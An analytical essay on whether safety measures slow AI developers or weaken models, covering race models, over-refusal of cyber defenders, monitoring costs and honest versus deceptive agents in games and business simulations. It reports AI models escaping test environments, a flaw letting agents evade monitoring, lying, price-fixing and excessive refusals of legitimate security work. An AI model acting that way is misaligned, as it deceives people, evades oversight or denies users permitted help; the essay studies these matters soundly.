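Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, so in their model a careless team is always faster than an equally able careful one. In practice carelessness can also cause delays. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but may suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained. Suppose a careful developer needs 12 months and a careless one needs 8, but the careless one has a 60 per cent chance of a ruinous accident on the way. The careful developer will finish first more often than not. An accident that harmed only the public would not hold the careless developer back unless customers or a government made it stop.

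Skipping safety could also take extra work if it means departing from a method known to work. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that organisations competing with the first builder of a powerful AI would probably build theirs in almost exactly the same way. He therefore thought it unlikely that aligned and misaligned systems would exist at the same time. A commenter asked why a competitor wouldn't skimp on alignment if alignment cost money and the system could do its everyday tasks without it. Hubinger replied that anyone building an AI will want it to be aligned, and that copying a method that has already worked is the easiest and least risky way to align it.

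Both are partly right, because some safety measures are easier to remove than others. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models more closely during training and testing added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run what it monitored. A company trying to catch up could switch off such monitoring and save that computing power. But training a model to stay within its instructions also helps make it useful, so a company that dropped this training might not have a product it could sell.

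Hubinger's argument also assumes that followers want what the leader wanted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects working on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count doesn't show that any of these projects could keep up with the leading companies. If followers copy the leader, they will also copy its mistakes, so a leader that wrongly believes its AI is aligned could cause misaligned AIs to spread around the world.

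### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Similarly, in the 2013 model, when all capabilities are public, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows.

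The year's first well-documented pause followed an accident. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

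Anthropic first responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In mid-August, Axios had noted that neither company was stopping.

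In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several competing companies soon voiced support. But the only step Anthropic committed to without waiting for the others was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. That step does not limit Anthropic's speed, so it puts the company at little disadvantage in the race.

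OpenAI's second pause began after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. The company resumed training its most capable models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting.

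OpenAI also gave up a product on 28 September, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because the update frequently ignored instructions. The next day it launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. OpenAI replaced the scrapped update with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The case supports Hubinger's side of the argument, because a model that exceeds its authority is both less safe and a worse product.

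### Did the pauses cost OpenAI its place?

So far, rivals have not obviously gained from the pauses. Gulf News reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, with $11.6 billion against $6.7 billion, but those figures are for the second quarter, which ended before the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

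The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had delayed OpenAI by the full 25 days, Gan's figures imply that its chance of winning a level three-way race would have fallen only from 33 to 32 per cent. But in a takeoff that lasts a few weeks, a 25-day delay could decide the race. A company that can pause in 2026 with little effect on its chances may therefore be unable to do so later.

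These pauses are also a poor measure of how much safety slows a developer down, because they resulted partly from precautions OpenAI had not taken earlier. Based on later tests, OpenAI believed the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it had not applied the same protection throughout its research. In this case, skipping a safety measure seems to have lost more time than it saved. But OpenAI chose to stop, and a developer that didn't care what its agents attacked could have continued training.

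Short pauses may also have improved safety too little. OpenAI had just spent weeks hardening its systems when the September incident happened. In October the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on an earlier review that had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If effective protection takes years, the experience of 2026 is weak evidence of how much it would slow a developer down.

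Answering this requires knowing how much safety work delays a developer in reaching a given level of capability. Companies could publish how much staff time and computing power that work takes and how long it delays them. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could record when each company first reached the same level, and compare its progress before and after a pause. Axios found that every major AI laboratory had reported recent cyber incidents and that several were slowing some of their work at the same time, so there is no clean comparison from 2026. The clearest evidence that building safely loses the race would be a developer that dropped both safety training and monitoring, had no accident that stopped it, and then overtook companies with similar resources that had kept both.

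## Do safety measures make a finished system weaker?

Safety measures may make a finished system weaker even if they don't delay its development. Safety training can damage a model's other skills, and rules about what it may help with can stop it from doing legitimate work. Checking what the system does once it is running also takes time and computing power.

### Training

Safety training changes the same parameters that hold everything else a model has learned, so teaching it to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at unrelated tasks. OpenAI saw a similar effect in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings of its answers. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, although OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. That year Anthropic also reported that similar training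 made its small models worse at many tasks, while its larger ones, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did as well as before or better.

That pattern has not held everywhere, and the tax has not vanished as models have grown. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which training on human ratings again cost models some skill at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Their best remedy, blending the parameters from before and after the training, reduced the loss but didn't quite eliminate it.

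The largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two sets of examples. Every refusal in DirectRefusal follows the same short piece of thinking, while each refusal in SafeChain follows long reasoning about the question. They then tested the model on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions.

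| Stage of training | Average accuracy on the three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe, and DirectRefusal then lowered its accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. But the model may have learned to stop thinking early as well as to refuse. Separating these effects would require training another copy on equally brief answers to harmless questions, which the main experiments did not do.

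Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same base. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's science score by only 1 percentage point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, but it also cut the share of harmful answers only from 51 to 42 per cent. LIMO32B's score fell by 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Since LIMO32B didn't become any safer, its lower score can't have been the result of greater safety.

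If badly matched examples cause much of the harm, a model might do better when trained on examples it writes itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tests this by steering a model towards refusal, recording how it reasons, and training it on the results. A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) trained this way was safer than one trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and reasoned about as well. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other remedies, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. It also cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning can give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning, so DirectRefusal's brevity probably doesn't fully explain why training on it weakens reasoning.

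Researchers don't agree on whether some loss is inevitable. The 2025 survey makes inevitability part of its definition of a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) leaves the matter to measurement. If *J*(*θ*₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and *J*(*θ*) is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = *J*(*θ*) − *J*(*θ*₀),

and the model has paid a tax only if Δ is negative. By this measure s1.1-32B paid 7.1 points for SafeChain and 30.9 for DirectRefusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming an unavoidable loss. That seems right, since on the science questions alone the losses in Huang's experiments ranged from 1 point to 23, depending on the model and the examples. All of these experiments also added safety in a short final stage, which took about ten minutes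 for DirectRefusal. A company that works safety into months of training might lose much less.

### Refusals

None of these tests measures how many legitimate requests a model refuses. A request usually doesn't show who sent it or why. On the blog Windows on Theory, Barak imagines a biology question that 90 per cent of people ask for good reasons and 10 per cent for bad ones. A model that refuses to answer it turns away nine people with good reasons for every one with bad reasons, who may find the answer elsewhere.

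The problem is worst in computer security, where defenders study the same malicious code that attackers write. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured it using 2,390 exchanges between AI models and students in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against attacks by professionals. Every request was legitimate. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the models refused 12.2 per cent outright. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests to help make a system harder to break into, 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software, and 18.9 per cent of those about responding to an attack in progress.

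The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They also refused more often when students explained that they were authorised defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* suggests that the models treated such explanations as attempts to trick them. Alternatively, students may have explained themselves mostly when their requests looked dangerous. Either way, a model can't safely trust a claim of authorisation, because an attacker can make the same claim.

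The models in the competition never refused to analyse logs, the records of what has happened on a computer. But according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI providers' safeguards blocked its requests for log analysis in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems. Its staff had first sent the logs, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, to leading commercial models. Hugging Face didn't name the models, as Fortune (2026) noted, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

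The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face could work around the refusals only because a capable model without those safeguards was available and the company had the machines to run it. A hospital under attack might not have the hardware or anyone who knew how to set it up.

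*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, is named after the disadvantage that responders with restricted models have against unconstrained adversaries. Complaints like this were common by the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Cautious models refuse requests to build working attacks, but defenders often need one to find out whether a suspected flaw is dangerous and whether a repair has fixed it, as NCC Group's chief scientist, Chris Anley, explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026).

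### Trusted access

Developers can't tell who sent a request from its wording, so they have begun to check the person. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards, which screen requests to a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red adds models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and do specialised security work better.

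OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent with the usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Nearly all of Sol's refusals therefore came from its own training, which removing an outside filter doesn't change. But OpenAI chose requests at the dangerous end of security work, where it wants the ordinary model to refuse, so the figures don't measure how often the model refuses a typical defender.

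Refusing less did not make GPT-5.6-Cyber better at everything. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into full attacks, it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access within the standard step limit. It also did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI blamed on its shorter reports. Lifting a restriction lets a model attempt more tasks, but doesn't by itself make it better at them.

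Trusted access also has drawbacks. Applicants need to prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements, and since September 2026 individual members have had to use hardware security keys. They may also have to wait for the best models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, only a small group that included the US government got its full security abilities, although Fortune (2026) reported plans to extend access through Daybreak Blue. According to a later OpenAI list, which includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue members get reduced refusals on several older models but normally only the standard safeguards on the newest, so defenders with Blue access alone normally have to choose between the strongest model and one that refuses less.

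InternetUA reports that even verified users complain that the same request can get a full answer one day, a cut-down one on another, and a refusal on a third. Some teams have moved to open models they can run themselves, partly because of refusals and partly to avoid sending unpublished flaws, which can be worth millions of dollars, to anyone else's servers.

### Oversight

Barak would rather detect misuse than rely on refusals. If a developer flags a suspicious request for investigation but still answers it, honest users lose nothing, so the developer can flag many more requests than it could refuse. An attacker also has to avoid detection on every attempt, whereas getting past refusals takes only one success. The developer pays for monitoring and investigation instead of making the system less capable. This doesn't help when the harm happens before anyone can investigate.

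The extra computing power needed for safety could become large. OpenAI's estimate of 20 per cent extra covered closer monitoring during training and testing, and Barak suggests that monitoring an AI may eventually take more computing power than running it. A safe AI would then need more than twice the hardware of an unmonitored rival to do the same work.

Developers can reduce the computing power that safety checks need by giving most activity only a light check. Anthropic's security filter for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, starts with a small probe that monitors the model's internal activity for anything related to hacking. A separate AI then examines only the conversations the probe flags. If that second check takes as much computing power as producing the answer, and the probe flags 5 per cent of conversations, the second check adds 5 per cent to the total. Running it on every conversation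 would double the total. However, conversations that the probe misses get no further check.

Monitoring is also easier when a model reasons in words that an overseer can follow. A developer can often replace a large model with a smaller one that thinks for longer and get similar results with reasoning that is easier to monitor, but this takes more computing power. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers described this extra computing power as a "monitorability tax".

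Human approval mainly slows an agent down. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions at two seconds each, and one in every hundred needs human approval, which takes five minutes. The agent works for 33 minutes and waits for 50, so it takes two and a half times as long as a rival that needs no approval. If both agents become ten times faster, the rival finishes in just over 3 minutes, but the supervised agent still waits for 50 and takes 16 times as long. This handicap grows as AI gets faster, unless fewer actions need approval or software does the approving.

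OpenAI is moving towards automatic review. It urges Daybreak customers to use software that checks any action needing special permission before the agent carries it out. This removes most of the waiting, but customers then depend on the software to detect dangerous actions. OpenAI also advises them to keep their agents away from the open internet and important systems. That is sensible for research, but an agent can't defend an important system without access to it.

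### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, provide something close to a natural experiment on safety filters. The two models have identical parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has filters against dangerous work in biology and computer security. Mythos has looser filters and is available only to approved users. When a filter stops a request to Fable, an older or less restricted Claude model usually answers instead.

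On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult engineering and scientific tasks, Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap of about 5 points is roughly twice its standard error. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In the previous pair, Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, by 45 per cent to 42.

In computer security, Fable loses nearly everything that the new model gained. The filters intervened consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. When they intervene, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, so Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tests. Anthropic intended this, but it admits that the filters also block some harmless work. They interfere with defensive programming less than Fable 5's filters did but more than Claude Opus 5's do.

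Elsewhere the filters seldom intervene at any one step, but a long task has many steps. When teams of Fable agents rebuilt computer programs in one test, another model had to take over at least once in 72 per cent of attempts, though in under 1 per cent of all turns. If each turn has a 0.5 per cent chance of setting off a filter, a 250-turn task has about a 71 per cent chance of at least one interruption. Interruptions did little harm in the rebuilding test because the substitute model was capable, but an interruption can also end the task. On Toolathlon, a test of office and research work, the filters terminated 4 of Fable's 324 attempts, which lowered its score by at most 1.2 percentage points.

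Some safeguards make a finished system almost no less useful. Without special instructions, the model answered 94.7 per cent of harmful requests harmlessly and refused none of the harmless ones. With the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, it answered 99.5 per cent of harmful requests harmlessly and refused 0.34 per cent of the harmless ones. That is a small increase in needless refusals for stopping most of the harmful answers, at least on the everyday subjects in this test.

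The comparison can't show whether safety training made Fable and Mythos weaker, because both have been through it. Only tests of Anthropic's "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, could show that. Anthropic used this version in a test of political manipulation, but it ran all the general capability tests in the *System Card* on the finished Fable and Mythos.

### Why the strongest models are also safety-trained

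The developers who put the most work into safety generally have the strongest models. Models without safety training do not lead the rankings, though one might expect them to if the training did serious damage. Fable 5.1, with its filters on, scored 31.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks in a simulated company, against 19.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which has also had extensive safety training. Fable 5.1 also came first in an independent ranking of professional work by the company Artificial Analysis.

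But they also have the most computing power and the largest research staffs. Suppose a model would score 60 without safety measures and scores 57 with them, while a careless developer with a tenth of the resources builds one that scores 45. The safe model leads by 12 points even though safety measures lowered its score by 3. Nobody has published a comparison between a leading model and an otherwise identical one that never had safety training, so we can't conclude from a high ranking that safety measures don't weaken a model.

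The rankings show that other advantages can outweigh the performance lost to safety measures. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 lost 5 points to its filters but scored nearly 14 points higher than Fable 5. A safe AI one model generation ahead of its rival could lose that much and stay ahead. But if the rival is a copy of the safe AI with its safeguards removed, the safe AI has no such lead, and any performance it loses to the safeguards leaves it behind.

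How much a copy would gain from losing its safety training depends partly on how separate refusal is from the model's other abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews evidence that, in some models, specific components control refusal and are fairly separate from general knowledge and reasoning. If that were true of all safety training, adding it would barely weaken a model, and an attacker who removed it would get a model that was willing to do more but not much smarter. But *EvalSafetyGap* warns that these results don't establish that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

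### Reliability as a capability

Barak regards safety as a capability, and expects it to become critical to AIs' usefulness as they do more work on their own. Suppose a task has 200 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 step out of 100 will finish 13 per cent of such tasks, while one that makes a mistake in 1 step out of 1,000 will finish 82 per cent. Training that keeps an agent within its instructions may therefore improve its performance more than a modest gain in intelligence would.

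For example, the programming test FrontierCode fails any solution that changes files outside the task, even if the change is helpful. When Fable 5.1 spent more effort on each task, it got more of the programming right, but its overall score fell because it made more changes that nobody had asked for. Its predecessor stayed within the task more often and scored higher. The unrequested changes were mostly harmless additions such as comments, but an agent that is free to alter a bank's computers also needs to stay within its task.

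This argument applies to only some safety measures. Refusing to help with a cyberattack makes an agent less useful to an attacker, so a ruthless developer could keep the training that makes its AI reliable but leave out the refusals and human approvals. Barak also warns that markets may take time to reward safety. Commercial aviation had strong reasons to avoid crashes, but took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre about a hundredfold.

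### What would settle the matter

To measure how much safety training weakens a model, a developer could take two copies of the same leading model, give both the same training for general skills, and add safety training to only one. A third copy could get an equal amount of extra training on harmless material, to show how much of any loss might come from further training of any kind. Anthropic could provide part of this comparison now by publishing its helpful-only model's scores on ordinary mathematics, programming and science tests, which would reveal little that could help an attacker. The comparison would be imperfect if some of the safety work came earlier in training.

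Scores alone would not show how much refusals and oversight hinder a defender, so each copy should also defend a realistic network against the same attacks. The safety-trained copy would work under its normal filters, monitoring and approval rules. The testers would record how many attacks each copy stopped, how long it took, including time spent waiting for people, and how much computing power it used. They could then repeat the test with trusted access and with automatic approval to find out how much of the performance loss comes from rules that a developer could relax for a trusted defender.

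## Do honest AI agents lose to dishonest ones?

An AI with moral limits has fewer strategies to choose from, and a rule against lying is the easiest limit to test. AI agents already negotiate, trade and fight wars against one another in games, and game theorists worked out decades ago when lying should benefit the liar.

### When deceit pays

Suppose A and B promise to cooperate, and each then decides in secret whether to keep the promise. A's points come first in each cell:

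| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks its promise | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents, A and B, each choose whether to keep a promise to the other or cheat. If B keeps its promise, A gets 5 points for cheating and 3 for honesty. If B cheats, A gets 1 for cheating and nothing for honesty. A does better by cheating either way, and so does B, so they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. In a single round, an agent that always keeps its promises loses to one that cheats.

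This can reverse if the agents expect to meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *w*, and B cooperates until A cheats, then never cooperates again. If A stays honest, it can expect 3/(1 − *w*) points in total. If it cheats at once, it gets 5 points now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Staying honest gives A the higher expected total whenever *w* is above one half.

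The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this around 1980 by inviting experts to submit programs that would play 200 rounds against each other for the points in the table. The shortest of the 14 entries, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. None of the top eight programs was ever the first to cheat. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for Tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

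Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent. It loses 204 to 199 against a program that always cheats. It wins tournaments because two copies of it earn 600 points each from their match, while two cheats earn 200 each. In a tournament of two copies and one cheat, each copy totals 799 points and the cheat totals 408. So honesty is an advantage when there are other cooperative agents to deal with and both sides of a deal can gain. Both conditions may be absent in a war between two AIs, and an AI destroyed by a betrayal cannot retaliate.

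Dishonest agents can also form alliances. In a 2004 rerun of the tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Most of these programs then let a few chosen partners exploit them, and those partners took the top three places.

### Promises that others can check

Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate without a shared history. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cheats. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, even in a single round. Neither player can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then cheat.

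Requiring identical text is fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a program that cooperates outright one time in 100. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two copies of this program play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. A program that always cheats averages only 1.04 points against this one.

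An AI that could prove its honesty might gain allies in the same way. Suppose a company can earn 1 point alone, or join an AI in a project that earns it 3 points if the AI keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't. The company should join if it thinks the AI is more than one-third likely to keep its word. An AI with a proof will always find partners on these terms, while one suspected of lying may find none.

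Today's AIs can't offer that proof. Nobody can yet read a neural network's parameters and reliably predict what it will do in a new situation. A rival that has inspected one set of parameters also can't be sure the AI is running on them. A good record helps less than it seems to, because an AI that plans a single decisive betrayal looks like an honest one until it betrays someone.

### Was Cicero honest?

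Researchers often test negotiating agents on the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players command the great powers of Europe in 1901. Players negotiate in private, then write secret orders that take effect at the same time. The game involves no luck. A unit often needs an ally's support to win a fight, but players don't have to keep their promises.

Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, was the first AI to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. A planning program chose its moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the moves planned at the time. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average. Meta described it as largely honest and said it would not intentionally backstab its allies.

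Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a survey of AI deception published in 2024. Playing as France, Cicero had planned with Germany to attack England, then promised to defend England if anyone entered the North Sea. It also abandoned allies when they were no longer useful. Some of these betrayals are compatible with a narrow kind of honesty, because Cicero made a new plan every turn and could describe its intentions accurately, then break its word a turn later. That doesn't excuse its promise to England, which contradicted what it had just arranged with Germany.

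Another group of researchers compared what Cicero told its opponents with the moves it then made. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), but its messages were often incoherent and didn't match its next moves. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, called the messages "garbage". Cicero seems to have won mainly by moving its armies better than people did, so its victories are weak evidence about whether honesty or deceit helps an agent win.

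### Did o3 win by lying?

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In June 2025 the media company Every ran matches between 18 of them, seven at a time. Every's *AI Diplomacy* claims that the most successful models learned to lie and betray other players. It describes OpenAI's o3 as a schemer and says Anthropic's Claude models often preferred peace to victory. Parrott's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* adds that the Claude models stayed collaborative even when they needed deception to survive. In the most often retold match, o3 won over Claude Opus 4 by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and later eliminated Claude.

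The matches are evidence that a trusting model can lose to a deceitful one, but they don't show how often this happens or whether o3 would have won without deceit. Alex Duffy, who built the game for Every, later ran more controlled tests with Paech and other colleagues, reported in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025). Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. A model's score combined how long it survived and how much territory it held, with a bonus for winning early.

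The best scores were 41.2 for o3 and 40.6 for Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each with a margin of error of more than 3 points. The two models also played games without messages, so neither could lie, and o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. If deception had been the main reason for o3's success, it should have done worse without messages. Duffy and colleagues suspected that messaging had held o3 back, because good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

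They didn't measure how often o3 kept its promises, and their published scores include no Claude model, so they couldn't confirm either half of Every's story. They tracked promises by four other models over eight games each. Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent of its promises and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent. Gemini scored 39.5, about a point lower than Kimi, a difference well within the margins of error.

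Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes rather than lies. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and Duffy and colleagues counted failures to act as broken promises. The four models broke most of their promises to support another player's units. Keeping such a promise requires an order that models often get wrong. The judge was also an AI, and in a check on 50 messages, three versions of it agreed only 84 per cent of the time.

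In another test the researchers made every other power Turkey's enemy and told the model playing Turkey to win them over using one assigned method. Lies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but so did sincere apologies. A fake command from an administrator, telling the other players to obey, changed their attitudes more than twice as much as the best of these methods. All the targets were copies of Mistral-Small, a small model that nobody had warned about such tricks. A more capable target might have ignored the command and checked the lies.

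### Rival vending machines

The most recent evidence comes from business simulations. The startup Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a vending machine, and scores it on how much money it has after a simulated year. In the Arena version of the test, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

Early results seemed to favour ruthless agents. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 earned an average of just over $8,000 in five solo runs, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and formed a price-fixing cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. But in April 2026 GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own product, but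 Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real.

Three later rounds allow a closer look at profits and conduct. Andon Labs published the June results in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the September results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). For July, TechFeed reported the balances, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported the number of broken truces.

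| Round in 2026 | Games | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 5 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both beat Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 joined when asked, GPT-5.5 never joined |
| July | 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Sol broke 2 truces, Opus 5 broke 11, Kimi K3 broke 1 |
| September | 4 | GPT-6 Sol about $10,500, Claude Opus 5.5 about $8,100, Grok 4.7 about $7,900 | All three lied to suppliers, none fixed prices |

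The worst-behaved model did not win in June or July. OpenAI's models won in April without any known lies and in September with some, which suggests they are better at running the business. In the solo version, where Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra "never lied", Astra has the highest score, $15,515. Claude Opus 5, which invented competitors' prices, averaged $11,182. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives margins of about $1,100 and $2,100 on these figures.

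Individual lies did save money. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price, cutting the cost by about a quarter. A real wholesaler might have asked for an invoice before matching the price.

Cheating a rival brought a shorter-lived gain. According to Inc. Russia, in July GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus cut its own price to $2.14, and Sol complained to management that Opus had broken the agreement. This is roughly what the theory predicts when agents meet every day. But price-fixing makes honest behaviour harder to count, because a model that keeps its promise to a cartel is honest with its partners while cheating its customers.

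The best evidence that honesty costs an agent money comes from Claude Opus 4.8. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that difference may have come from Opus 4.7 lying about other offers.

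Most of Opus 4.8's other failures had nothing to do with scruples. It often left its machine nearly empty, charged more than customers would pay, and sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did. An honest agent doesn't have to believe what others tell it, so falling for fraud is a lack of skill. Opus 4.8 also did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less, probably because it then filled its memory more slowly and forgot less. That change would not have helped so much if honesty had been the main problem.

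Claude Opus 5.5 is another case where better behaviour came with lower earnings. Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5 in solo runs, where there are no competitors to fix prices with, so refusing to join cartels can't explain the difference.

Four to six games per round are too few to rank models by honesty, and the setting favors cheating. Each model played under a human pseudonym, so it couldn't carry a reputation into the next game. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them. The models also often identified the setting as a simulation, and Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers weren't real. Honest models might do better in a market where suppliers share information about bad customers.

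### Training to win

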